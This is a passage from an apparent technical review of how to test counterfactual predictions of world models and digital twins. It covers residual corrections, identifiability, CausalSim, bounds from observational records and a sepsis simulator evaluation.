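A small intervention may disappear in the noise, while a large one may hit a limit or trigger a different response, as may have happened with the patches warmed by 4 K. If the temperature at three hours has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees across otherwise identical runs, the average difference over n independent pairs has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/n). Measuring a 0.3-degree effect with a standard error of 0.1 degrees takes 50 pairs. In a simulator, giving both runs in a pair the same random disturbances can greatly reduce this number, and each pair then shows what would have happened in one particular case.

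Combinations of changes should have their own score. A model may correctly predict the effect of changing the valve or the weather alone but fail when both change, especially if one alters the effect of the other. An open window, for example, halves the valve's eventual effect. Developers can train on single changes and some pairs, and keep other pairs for the test.

Every score needs a lower and an upper reference point. The lower one is the score for predicting no effect. A simple linear model is a useful additional baseline, since Falasca found that one reproduced average responses quite well. For the upper reference, evaluators can use an oracle like Vakalis's or repeat the experiment on the real system and measure how closely the two results agree. If the model's predictions differ from the real results no more than the repeated results differ from each other, the test cannot show any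 further improvement.

Evaluators also need to count independent cases correctly. Vakalis tested each Cheetah model on 96 groups of related cases, with three starting states per group and six action comparisons per state. That makes 1,728 comparisons, but those within a group tend to succeed or fail together. If their correlation were 0.5, they would carry only as much information as about 182 independent comparisons (1,728/(1 + 17 × 0.5)). Vakalis therefore calculated uncertainty by resampling whole groups. For claims about a training method instead of one trained model, the independent cases are training runs, and three runs on Finger Spin showed only that results vary widely.

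The test suite should also include ordinary tests. Mahesh and colleagues required their climate emulator to respond correctly to CO2 and an idealized disturbance, and also to stay accurate over ten years of unchanged climate and conserve moisture. Their modified version of ACE passed all four tests.

A developer who uses one set of interventions to choose a model needs a separate set, unused until the end, to test it. Subel and Zanna used the mid-Holocene climate to choose a version of their emulator, so that climate could no longer provide an unbiased test of that version.

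## Can a model say what would have happened in one particular case?

It is 0 °C outside, the valve is half open, and the room settles at 13 °C instead of the 15 °C a model predicted. The tenant asks how warm the room would have been that day with the valve at 0.7. A model that passes every test in the previous section can correctly predict 21 °C for an average day. But on this day, something nobody recorded made the room 2 degrees colder than expected. Engineers face the same kind of question when they investigate an accident or try to tell a bad decision from bad luck.

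### Two models that agree on every experiment

Perfect knowledge of interventions does not settle what would have happened in one particular case. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) shows this with a small example. A hidden disturbance U is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Under action A, the outcome is U. Under action B, the outcome is U in one model and 1 − U in another, so in both models it is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. But if A gave 0.9 in a particular case, B would have given 0.9 under the first model and 0.1 under the second. No records or experiments can show which model is right, because each case receives only one action and every new trial has a new value of U.

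Suppose someone takes action A and the outcome is 0.9. The first model predicts that the outcome would also have been 0.9 under action B, while the second predicts 0.1. Switching from A to B carries no risk in the first model, where it never changes the outcome, but it lowers the outcome in half of all cases in the second. The average effect of switching is zero in both models, so an audit of average effects cannot distinguish them.

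The guess that minimizes the largest possible error is halfway between 0.9 and 0.1, which is 0.5. The halfway point between u and 1 − u is 0.5 for every u, so this guess is the same whatever happened.

A more powerful model does not remove the ambiguity. Some generative models produce each outcome by passing random noise through an invertible function. We can run the function backwards to find the noise behind an observed outcome, then reuse that noise under another action. This gives a definite but arbitrary answer. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that we can relabel the noise separately for each action, for example by swapping u and 1 − u under action B alone, without changing any prediction that data could test.

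### Infer the disturbance, change the action, predict

A counterfactual answer requires an assumption about how the same disturbance acts under different actions. Given such an assumption, we can apply Pearl's three-step procedure, which *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah, 2023) describes as abduction, action and prediction. Abduction uses the observed outcome to infer the disturbance. The action step replaces the mechanism of the variable we want to set, and prediction then runs the changed model with the inferred disturbance.

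Assume that a hidden draught carried heat out of the room at a constant rate. Like the guests and sunshine in the first section, it would have shifted the settled temperature by the same amount at either valve setting, so the answer is

13 + (21 − 15) = 19 °C

Suppose instead that there was no draught and the valve was worn, letting through only 13/15 of the usual heat. This also explains the 13 °C. But a worn valve loses more heat the further it opens, so at 0.7 the room would have reached 21 × 13/15 = 18.2 °C.

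The two answers differ by 0.8 degrees here and by 2 degrees for a fully open valve. The reading of 13 °C fits both explanations equally well.

### Reusing the prediction error

The draught calculation also works for models that predict from images. *Counterfactual World Models* applies it to JEPAs, or joint-embedding predictive architectures, which predict a list of numerical features describing the next image instead of its pixels. Let z be the features of the current image, z⁺ those of the image observed after action a, and μ(z, a) the model's prediction. The estimate for another action a′ is

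ẑ⁺(a′) = z⁺ + μ(z, a′) − μ(z, a)

The observed outcome already includes the effect of the disturbance, so the correction only adds the model's estimate of the effect of changing the action. This estimate is the difference between an ordinary world model's predictions for the two actions, and it requires no retraining. The correction is exact if the effects of the action and the disturbance are separate and additive, and no other rule is exact in every such system.

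Real systems are seldom exactly additive, but many are approximately so over short times. The paper assumes that the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, like a boat's engine and an ocean current. After a short time h, the state is then

z + h p(z, a) + h q(z, ε) + R

where p is the push from the action, q the push from the disturbance ε, and R a remainder whose typical (root-mean-square) size is at most Ch² for some constant C. When we subtract the outcomes under two actions, q cancels. Only the two remainders can then depend on the disturbance, so the typical error of the correction is at most 2Ch², provided that the model's average predictions are right.

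Nothing moves far over a very short time, so an error that shrinks with the step length h is informative only if it shrinks faster than the disturbance's effect. That effect is usually proportional to h, and halving h halves the error relative to it. The ratio of squared error to squared effect falls to a quarter. The paper also proves that, for short steps, no method using the same kind of data has a substantially smaller worst-case error over all systems that meet these assumptions.

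The room example shows why the separate forces matter. Either a worn valve or a leaky window that raises the rate of heat loss by about 15% would make the room settle at 13 °C. For each fault, the table shows how much the correction overestimates the temperature at a valve setting of 0.7, if the room starts at the same temperature under both settings.

| Time after setting the valve | Leaky window | Worn valve |
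|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.003 °C | 0.06 °C |
| 30 minutes | 0.01 °C | 0.12 °C |
| 1 hour | 0.04 °C | 0.23 °C |
| Settled | 0.8 °C | 0.8 °C |

The leak affects the extra heat from the valve only after that heat has warmed the room, so halving the time cuts the error to about a quarter. The worn valve reduces the extra heat immediately, so halving the time only halves the error. With the constant draught, the error is always zero.

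### Results on simulated robots

The paper's main tests used simulated robots and other devices with hidden faults, such as an offset in a motor's target position. The researchers trained a predictor on about 8,000 recorded episodes per simulator, using features from image networks whose weights they kept fixed. To score the predictor, they replayed each event with the same starting state and disturbance but a different action.

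On four simulators (a robot hand, a ball-in-cup game, a robot arm and a moving glass of liquid), the correction raised the model's R², the share of variation in the true counterfactual outcomes that it explained, from 38–46% to 86–96%. An oracle that knew the true simulator and its full state, but not the outcome, reached only 49–51%, so knowing what happened improved predictions more than having a perfect model of what happens on average. Giving the correction the outcome of a different disturbance lowered R² to between −15% and 6%, so the gain came from information about the particular event.

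The size of the gain depends partly on the faults, which the researchers set to cause about half of the variation. Smaller faults would have left less to gain. The best scores also required a second network, trained on labeled images, to convert features into physical quantities such as joint angles. Correcting the features themselves, without those labels, gave 73–94%. On a fifth simulator, of an underwater vehicle, reaching 90–94% took sixteen times as much data.

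The researchers also asked which action would have reached a goal in the event that had just occurred. Actions chosen with the correction succeeded in 35–69% of replays, compared with 9–25% for the same model without it and 14–23% for a planner that used the true simulator but not the observed outcome. The correction helped at later steps only if the fault persisted. When the researchers removed all disturbances, carrying the correction forward reduced success by 4 to 15 percentage points because it then contained only the model's own error.

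### Contacts, folded coordinates and scaled commands

The correction can be worse than ignoring the outcome. One cause is contact between objects. In a task where a robot pushes a block, a small disturbance can decide whether the pusher touches the block, and a miss gives little information about what a hit would have done. Even with exact average predictions, the correction scored between −44% and 6% on the block's velocities, while predictions that ignored the outcome scored 20–39%.

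Another cause is a coordinate that has the same value for different states. The cosine of the underwater vehicle's pitch is the same whether its nose points 10 degrees up or 10 degrees down, so it doesn't show which way a disturbance pushed the vehicle. The correction scored −38% on the cosine but 100% on the sine, again with exact average predictions. Raw pixels are also unsuitable, because if a current has moved a boat, adding the difference between two average images leaves a blurred copy of the boat instead of moving it.

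The third failure is the worn valve's, a disturbance that scales the command. We can calculate how bad it is. If the disturbance multiplies the command, the correction's squared error, as a fraction of the squared error from ignoring the outcome, is

(a′ − a)² / a′²

For valve settings of 0.5 and 0.7, this ratio is (0.2/0.7)², or 0.08, so the correction still reduces the error from 2.8 degrees to 0.8. But robot commands can be positive or negative. If a and a′ vary independently around zero, the numerator is on average twice the denominator, and the correction doubles the squared error. The measured ratios were 2.01 for the simulated hand and 1.97 for the ball-in-cup game. With learned predictions on the hand, the correction lowered the score from 41–42% to about −12%.

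Ordinary records can reveal some of these cases. Worn valves of varying quality would make room temperatures 1.4 times as spread out at a setting of 0.7 as at 0.5, while constant draughts of varying strength would produce the same spread at both settings. But an equal spread does not prove the correction is safe, since U and 1 − U also have the same spread.

The correction also needs a model that predicts average effects correctly. The regression fitted to the proportional thermostat's records implied that opening the valve by a tenth cools the room by 1 degree. With that regression, the correction would give 13 − 2 = 11 °C. *Counterfactual World Models* avoids this problem by drawing actions at random. It warns that a model could learn the wrong effects from the logs of an operator who felt the wind and steered against it.

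### Matching ranks

Invertible causal models allow the disturbance to act in more general ways. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues assume that, for each setting of the direct causes, every value of the disturbance produces a different outcome, so we can work out the disturbance from the outcome and its direct causes. Additive disturbances and disturbances that scale an effect are both special cases.

As the relabeling example showed, invertibility is not enough. Nasr-Esfahany and Kiciman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models*, state that all models that fit the data must also recover the same disturbance, apart from a relabeling that does not depend on the action. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues show that this holds for a single numerical outcome if the disturbance is independent of the action and increasing it always moves the outcome in the same direction,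 whichever action is taken. The model with outcomes U and 1 − U breaks the second condition, because a larger U raises the outcome under A and lowers it under B.

Under these conditions, a case keeps its rank when the valve setting changes. If 13 °C is colder than 90% of days with the valve at 0.5, the counterfactual is the temperature colder than 90% of days with the valve at 0.7. That temperature is 19 °C in a building where only draughts vary and 18.2 °C in one where only valve wear varies. In both buildings, the right answer can be calculated from the records without identifying the fault. If draughts and wear both vary, one temperature reading is not enough to separate their effects, and the case's rank may change with the valve setting.

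Ranks also have no obvious equivalent when the outcome has several dimensions, such as a robot's position. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove a separate result for that case. It requires recorded variables that vary enough and explain all the dependence between the action and the disturbance. Another of their results covers a single numerical outcome when a hidden common cause affects both the action and the outcome. It requires an instrumental variable that strongly influences the action and has at least as many possible values as the action.

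### CausalSim

Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022), in *CausalSim*, rely on randomized trials. They studied software that chooses the quality of each few seconds of streamed video. Developers often test a new version by replaying download speeds recorded under an old one. But those speeds depend partly on the quality the old version chose, because a small download may finish before the connection reaches full capacity. CausalSim infers the hidden state of the network from the recorded speed and choice, then predicts the speed under a different choice.

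Their simplest example assumes that the hidden condition multiplies the effect of the action. Because users are assigned to software at random, the average hidden condition is the same in every group, so the ratio of two groups' average outcomes equals the ratio of the actions' effects. In the room example, this ratio is 21/15 = 1.4, and the counterfactual is 13 × 1.4 = 18.2 °C. The residual correction instead adds the difference between the same two averages, which gives 13 + (21 − 15) = 19 °C. Both methods use averages from randomized groups, but choosing between a ratio and a difference requires an assumption about how the disturbance affects the outcome.

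The general theorem allows several hidden factors. It requires that the action does not change them, that outcomes are sums of a few products of action effects and hidden factors, and that the hidden factors can be recovered from the measurements. The trial must also include several sufficiently different control policies. Handling both draughts and valve wear would require at least two different measurements at each moment. The working version of CausalSim replaces the theorem's calculation with neural networks, which are more flexible but have no guarantee. One network predicts which software a user had from the inferred hidden state, and CausalSim trains the others to make that prediction fail.

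Alomar and colleagues tested CausalSim on more than ten months of data from Puffer, a public video streaming experiment, covering over 230,000 sessions. CausalSim's errors in predicting how often video stalled were at most 28%, compared with 49–68% for an expert-built simulator and 29–187% for an ordinary learned one. They then used CausalSim to improve the settings of one algorithm and deployed it. Video stalled 0.7 times as often with this algorithm as with a rival, whereas the expert-built simulator had predicted 1.34 times as often.

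The improvement held up with real users, which is strong evidence about interventions but much weaker evidence about individual sessions. Alomar and colleagues point out that nobody can generally check an individual trajectory on real data, because the same network conditions never recur with different software. They could check only distributions over many users, and models with opposite counterfactuals can produce the same distributions.

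### Causal structure inside a world model

*CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (Ding, Lai and colleagues, 2026) builds causal structure into the world model itself by inserting a module between the network that encodes an image and the one that predicts the next state. The module reorganizes the encoded state into variables connected by a learned causal graph without loops. The proof that the module finds the true graph assumes unlimited data, perfect optimization, an invertible link between the encoded state and the true causes, and training labels that fix what each variable means.

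Researchers tested the module in eight world models on each of four simulated domains. In each test, they changed something in the starting state, such as an object's position, reran the simulator, and checked whether the model could pick the resulting future from a list of candidates. The module raised the share of correct first choices in 21 of the 32 pairings of model and domain. In a simulation of three bodies attracting one another, one model improved from 11% to 41%. But in the chemistry domain, one model fell from 53% to 36%.

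Most of the improvement may come from changes to the training other than the causal module. In a separate comparison on the three-body task, the original model scored 11.5%, the full method 31%, and the method without the causal module 27.7%. The tests were also simpler than counterfactuals in the sense used here, because they changed a known starting state and did not require the model to infer a hidden disturbance from an outcome.

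*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proposes a model that would infer hidden properties such as mass and friction, as well as the momentary disturbance, from a robot's recorded movement. To handle contacts, the model would draw a new causal graph for each action. If a robot pushes a red block into a blue one, the graph has arrows from the gripper to the red block and from the red block to the blue one. If the robot had grasped the red block instead, the second arrow might disappear, while the inferred masses and friction would stay the same.

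Comparing plans under the same inferred conditions also reduces the number of simulated runs needed to rank them. If two plans' results are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.9 across conditions, the reduction is tenfold. Yang and colleagues also want to reject any new plan that would too often do worse than the current one under the same conditions. How often it would do worse depends on how the two plans' outcomes are linked, which ordinary data don't determine, so assuming the wrong link could make a risky plan look safe.

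Yang and colleagues' method, *WhatIf*, assumes that the robot's past actions depended only on recorded information and chance. They describe a detailed evaluation but report no results, so the method remains a proposal.

### Replaying the same event

With a simulator, a tester can directly measure counterfactual fidelity, which is how closely a model's counterfactual answers match the true ones. The tester uses paired runs like those in the previous section, always with the same disturbances in both, then gives the model the first outcome and scores its prediction of the second. Useful reference scores come from a predictor that ignores the first outcome and from one that copies it.

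Reusing the random seed does not always reproduce the disturbances. If one action causes a collision and the simulator draws extra random numbers to resolve it, every later gust of wind will differ between the two runs. Generating the disturbances in advance and assigning each one to a fixed time is safer. The replay also depends on the simulator's assumption about how disturbances act. A simulator that assumes every cold room is draughty will count 19 °C as correct even if the real valve was worn.

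Real systems rarely allow exact replays, but some disturbances last long enough for someone to try two actions. If the valve is worn, the tenant can open it to 0.7 the next day, in the same weather, and see the room settle at 18.2 °C. If the disturbance was instead a draught that has stopped by then, the tenant cannot test it this way. When no second trial is possible, past records can at best narrow the range of answers unless we add assumptions.

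### Checks that need no true answer

Other checks require only that a model's answers be consistent with one another. They come from three rules that structural causal models obey:

- Effectiveness: if we set the valve to 0.7, the valve in the counterfactual must be at 0.7. This is trivial for a number but not for a generated image.
- Composition: setting a variable to the value it already had must change nothing. For the valve at 0.5, the model must return the observed 13 °C.
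- Reversibility: in the form that suits learned models, changing the action and then changing it back must return the original outcome. If the model moves from 13 °C to 19 °C, treating 19 °C as the observation and returning the valve to 0.5 must give 13 °C.

A model that predicts only averages fails the composition check, because it returns 15 °C. But the draught model and the worn-valve model pass all three checks, although at most one of them is right about the room. Both models in the example with U and 1 − U also pass. Even a model that sets the valve as asked and always copies the observed temperature would pass. The residual correction satisfies composition and reversibility automatically, because the predictions it adds and subtracts cancel even when they are wrong.

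Yang and colleagues add a reversibility penalty to training. Their model generates a counterfactual, infers the hidden conditions from it, and must then recover the original outcome. They intend this to keep the inferred conditions independent of the action. The penalty can expose inconsistent inferences, but it cannot distinguish the two models in their proof of non-identification. Those models give outcomes of U and −U under the second action, and both recover the original outcome without error.

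### Some interventions are more robust than others

A model's counterfactuals should also not change much when its input is slightly corrupted. Benhamza, Clausel and Tami (2025), in *Counterfactual Robustness*, tested this with three generative models that learn causal variables from images. One dataset shows a pendulum, a light and the pendulum's shadow. The researchers fixed one variable at a time, such as the pendulum's angle or the shadow's length, and generated counterfactual images from both clean and corrupted inputs. They used 16 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and fog, at five severity levels, and measured how much the generated images changed as a group.

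When the corruption was noise, setting an effect (the shadow's position or length) gave more stable counterfactual images than setting a root cause (the pendulum's angle or the light's position). The pattern was similar in photographs of faces, where setting whether the eyes were open gave the most stable results and setting gender or smiling gave the least stable.

The causal graph suggests why. Noise in the image makes the model misjudge the pendulum's angle, and that error normally spreads to the shadow. Fixing the shadow's length stops this by cutting the arrows into it, whereas fixing the angle cuts no arrows because nothing in the graph causes the angle. Benhamza and colleagues score each arrow based on the paths that run through it, and use the scores to rank interventions from the graph alone. Their mathematical analysis covers one family of models and relies on an approximation,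 but the ranking broadly agreed with the noise experiments on both datasets.

An engineer could use such a ranking to decide which counterfactual answers to trust least when a camera is noisy. The ranking does not show whether the answers are correct.

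## Can a simulator be checked when only past records are available?

The researchers discussed in the previous section checked counterfactual answers by replaying events in a simulator, but the simulator may be wrong about the real system. The most direct check is to intervene on the real system and compare the results with the simulator's, but this can be dangerous, expensive or unethical. For example, it would be unethical to withhold treatment from a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, just to test a computer model of the patient.

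A digital twin is a simulator meant to match a particular real system or patient. The definition in the National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) also requires that data from the real system keep updating the twin and that the twin's predictions inform decisions. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) shows that past records alone can reveal that a twin is wrong about the results of actions, but can't establish that it is right without added assumptions that the records can't test.

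### Why a close match is not enough

Cornish and colleagues give the example of a digital twin for one model of car that is checked against records from a fleet. Hard braking works well with new brake pads but makes a car with old pads skid. The drivers know how old their pads are, but the records don't include the pads' age.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the cars have new pads and stop in 30 meters under hard braking, while the other half need 50. Drivers brake hard 90% of the time with new pads and 10% of the time with old ones. The recorded hard stops average 32 meters, but if every driver braked hard, the average would be 40. Judged against the records, a twin that ignores wear and predicts 30 meters looks more accurate than one that correctly predicts 40. Pad age confounds these records much as the weather confounded those of the heated room.

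Cornish and colleagues call a twin interventionally correct if, for every sequence of actions, its outcomes have the same distribution as the real ones would, given what we know at the start. It doesn't have to predict each individual outcome. Past records cannot establish this, because they don't show what the action of interest would have done in cases where people took a different one. We can fill in those missing outcomes in many ways without contradicting the records, and more records of the same kind don't change that.

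A simulator can be certified from past records if every action depended only on recorded information and chance, as in a randomized trial. It can also be certified if the recorded past and the chosen actions fully determine each outcome. This second condition may hold for some simple engineered systems, but it is much less plausible in a hospital, where doctors notice things that never enter the records.

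### Bounding the missing outcomes

Suppose doctors chose a treatment in 60% of cases, and the outcome in those cases averaged 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. What would the average have been if they had always chosen it? The treated cases contribute 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The other 40% contribute at least 0 and at most 0.4, because no outcome can lie outside the scale. So

0.3 ≤ average if always treated ≤ 0.7

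A twin that predicts 0.8 must be wrong, because the missing outcomes would have to average (0.8 − 0.3)/0.4 = 1.25, which is above the maximum of 1. This holds however strongly hidden factors influenced the doctors. The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. The records cannot narrow these bounds, because the missing outcomes might all have been 0 or all have been 1.

The width of the range equals the share of cases in which doctors chose something else. With an average of 0.5 among treated cases, the ranges are:

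| Share of cases treated | Possible average if always treated |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 60% | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.15 to 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.025 to 0.975 |

If nobody chose the treatment, the range covers the whole scale and the records cannot refute any prediction. Passing the test therefore means little when few people chose the treatment. Even when 60% chose it, twins that predict 0.35 and 0.65 both pass, although at most one is right.

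Bounds on effects are even weaker. Suppose the other 40% of patients all received a second treatment and their outcomes averaged 0.4. The average if everyone received the second treatment lies between 0.16 and 0.76, so the effect of choosing the first treatment over the second lies between 0.3 − 0.76 = −0.46 and 0.7 − 0.16 = 0.54. With only two actions, this range is always 1 wide and always includes zero, so these bounds alone can never show which treatment is better. The bounds on average outcomes can, however, refute a twin whose predictions are all too high by the same amount, even though it gets every effect right.

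### Sequences of actions

Treatment usually involves a series of decisions. Counting the whole series as a single action gives a wide range, because few patients receive any particular long series. Cornish and colleagues often get a narrower range by looking at a subgroup defined by readings taken during treatment. But if a patient's treatment departed from the series early, nobody knows whether later readings would have put that patient in the subgroup. Cornish and colleagues therefore keep all such patients in the calculation and give them the lowest possible outcome for the lower bound and the highest for the upper bound.

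Suppose we want to test a twin's prediction for giving fluids in both of the first two hours, among patients whose blood pressure is low after the first dose. Of 100 patients, 90 receive fluids in the first hour. Forty of them then have low pressure, and 36 of those receive fluids again. The calculation also includes the ten who received no fluids in the first hour, so 36 of 50 patients, or 72%, received fluids in both hours, and the range is 0.28 wide. If none of the ten belonged in the subgroup, the true range would be narrower and lie inside this one.

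Suppose only four of the 50 patients with normal pressure received a second dose. Then only 40 of the 100 patients followed the series, and the range for patients in general is 0.6 wide. Because doctors respond to readings, a series that is uncommon overall can be common among patients with certain readings.

### Allowing for chance

The bounds assume that we know the averages exactly. With a limited number of records, Cornish and colleagues add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent values is likely to be from the true average. For values between 0 and 1, the margin is

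√(ln(2/α) / 2n)

where α is the accepted risk of wrongly rejecting a correct twin. With 1,000 records and a risk of 5%, it is 0.043, which raises the upper bound in the worked case from 0.7 to 0.743. The twin's own average needs a margin too, because its runs involve chance. If 1,000 runs average 0.8, the lower limit is 0.757, and the test still rejects the twin. With 100 records and 100 runs, the two limits overlap and it doesn't.

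Testing many predictions at once requires stricter limits. To keep the total risk of a false rejection at 5% across 1,442 tests, the first rejection has to meet a limit of 0.05/1,442. Refuting the prediction of 0.8 would then take about 2,200 records and as many simulator runs.

### A test on sepsis patients

Cornish and colleagues applied the method to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. They compared the simulator's predictions with the records of 11,677 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, a database from the intensive care units of a Boston hospital. They used 5% of these patients to choose which predictions to test and the other 95% to test them.

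The study covered the first four hours of intensive care. In each hour, a patient received one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The researchers formed subgroups by sex, age and whether the quantity of interest was above or below its median. This gave 721 predictions about 14 quantities. They tested each prediction once for being too low and once for being too high. They ran Pulse 26,115 times with the same treatments.

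| Method | Hypotheses tested | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| New bounds, Hoeffding margins | 1,442 | 85 |
| New bounds, approximate margins from resampling | 1,442 | 281 |
| Manski's bounds without subgroups, Hoeffding margins | 690 | 22 |

The 85 rejections involved nine quantities, most often chloride (24) and sodium (21). Pulse consistently underestimated chloride and skin temperature and overestimated sodium and glucose. Comparing Pulse directly with the records would have been misleading. Of two bicarbonate examples, the test rejected the one in which Pulse's average was closer to the recorded average.

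Some of the rejections may reflect a wrong starting value in Pulse rather than a wrong response to treatment. Users could set only seven of a patient's characteristics at the start, such as age, heart rate and blood pressure, and Pulse gave the others default values. Of the 85 rejections, 83 concerned quantities that started at a default.

The test can also miss errors. The bounds need a minimum and a maximum, so the researchers cut off each quantity at the 20th and 80th percentiles of comparable records. A twin could therefore misjudge how extreme dangerous values become and still pass. The researchers did not reject any hypothesis about heart rate, but that doesn't show that Pulse's heart rates are accurate.

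### Adding an expert's causal graph

Further assumptions can narrow the range. In the worked case, if we assume the untreated patients would have averaged between 0.4 and 0.6 under treatment, the overall average must lie between 0.46 and 0.54. Cornish and colleagues suggest a related approach, sensitivity analysis, which assumes a limit on how strongly hidden factors could have influenced the actions.

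A causal graph drawn by experts can replace the range with a single estimate. If the fleet's records included pad age, and the graph showed it as the only common cause of braking style and stopping distance, we could average the hard stops separately for new and old pads. Weighting the two averages, 30 and 50 meters, equally gives the correct 40. If road conditions also affected both braking style and stopping distance, the estimate could be wrong again, and we might not be able to tell from the records.

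Somers, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Counterparts*, tested the digital twin of an industrial robot arm against an expert graph of how the joints should affect one another. They collected data from 105 runs of the twin, estimated the effect along a chosen arrow, and checked whether its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. *Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software* (2022) similarly reuses earlier runs to estimate the effects of changes, so not every test needs a new simulation.

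The evidence was clear for one expected arrow, from a joint's final angle to its angle halfway through the movement. Changing the final angle by 2.8 radians shifted the halfway angle by −1.45 radians (interval −1.92 to −0.98). For another expected arrow, from the first joint's starting angle to the second joint's halfway angle, the estimate was −0.14 (interval −0.62 to 0.34). Somers and colleagues concluded that the second joint's path in the twin did not depend on where the first joint started. Movements that pass a safety check in such a twin might endanger people working beside the real arm.

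The evidence for this fault is weaker than it looks. The interval includes zero, but it also includes effects more than 40% as large as the one in the first test, so it does not show that the effect is absent. The estimates are also proportional to the size of the change, so the 14 tests of each arrow all measure a single slope, which could miss a curved relationship. All the data came from the twin, so the study compared the twin with experts' expectations and not with the physical arm.

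### Staged validation

*The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) proposes a series of increasingly demanding checks for digital twins that simulate each person both with and without a treatment.

| Level | Check | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Outcomes under each treatment have the right overall distribution | Records |
| 1 | The same holds within subgroups | Records |
| 2 | The twin predicts each person's observed outcome | Records |
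| 3 | The average effect matches a known one | A randomized trial or a credible natural experiment |
| 4 | Conclusions hold up when the assumed link between a person's two outcomes changes | Further simulation |

Levels 0 to 2 compare the twin only with treatments that people actually received. To trust its predictions about the alternative, we have to assume that its accuracy carries over from one treatment to the other, and Laudy acknowledges that this can fail without warning. A twin that reproduced every recorded stop in the car fleet would pass all three levels, yet could still predict 32 meters instead of the correct 40 if every driver braked hard. Level 3 could expose the error, but it requires an experiment that is often unavailable.

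Passing Level 3 still doesn't validate claims about individuals. In Laudy's example, outcomes average 6 with treatment and 5 without, and both have a standard deviation of 2. One simulator assumes a correlation of 0.9 between a person's two outcomes, and in it treatment benefits 87% of people. Another assumes a correlation of −0.5, and in it treatment harms 39%. Both pass Levels 0 to 3.

Laudy puts the share of people who benefit between 60% and 100%, but the true range is wider because the two distributions overlap by about 80%. The treatment could therefore leave 80% of people unchanged while the other 20% gain about 5 points each. Laudy also notes that no simulator based on a large language model has yet passed the full sequence for a specific causal question.

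### Changed systems and undecided claims

Cornish and colleagues assume that the system does not change between when the records are collected and when the twin is used. In *Equilibrium Causal Digital Twins*, Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026) study systems with feedback that do change. They derive conditions under which a twin remains valid, chiefly that no changed mechanism affects the answer in question. If the twin is no longer valid, engineers can keep the unchanged mechanisms and re-estimate the others from the new system. They also show that two feedback systems can agree in every experiment in a finite set and still differ on a counterfactual, like the models with outcomes U and 1 − U in the previous section.

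*Concordance Plausibility Check for Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twins* (Farzi, Kipps and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging each of a digital twin's claims separately instead of approving the twin as a whole. A twin might be credible about a drug's average effect but not about what the drug would have done for one patient. A claim fails if it fails any mandatory check, however well it does on the others, and passes only if it passes all of them. Otherwise the verdict is "indeterminate".

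A prediction cannot pass just because it lies within a range too wide to be informative. Agreement between a simulator and medical literature is weaker evidence if both rely on the same patients. Farzi and colleagues have not yet tested the procedure on real or simulated twins, and they expect indeterminate verdicts may be common.
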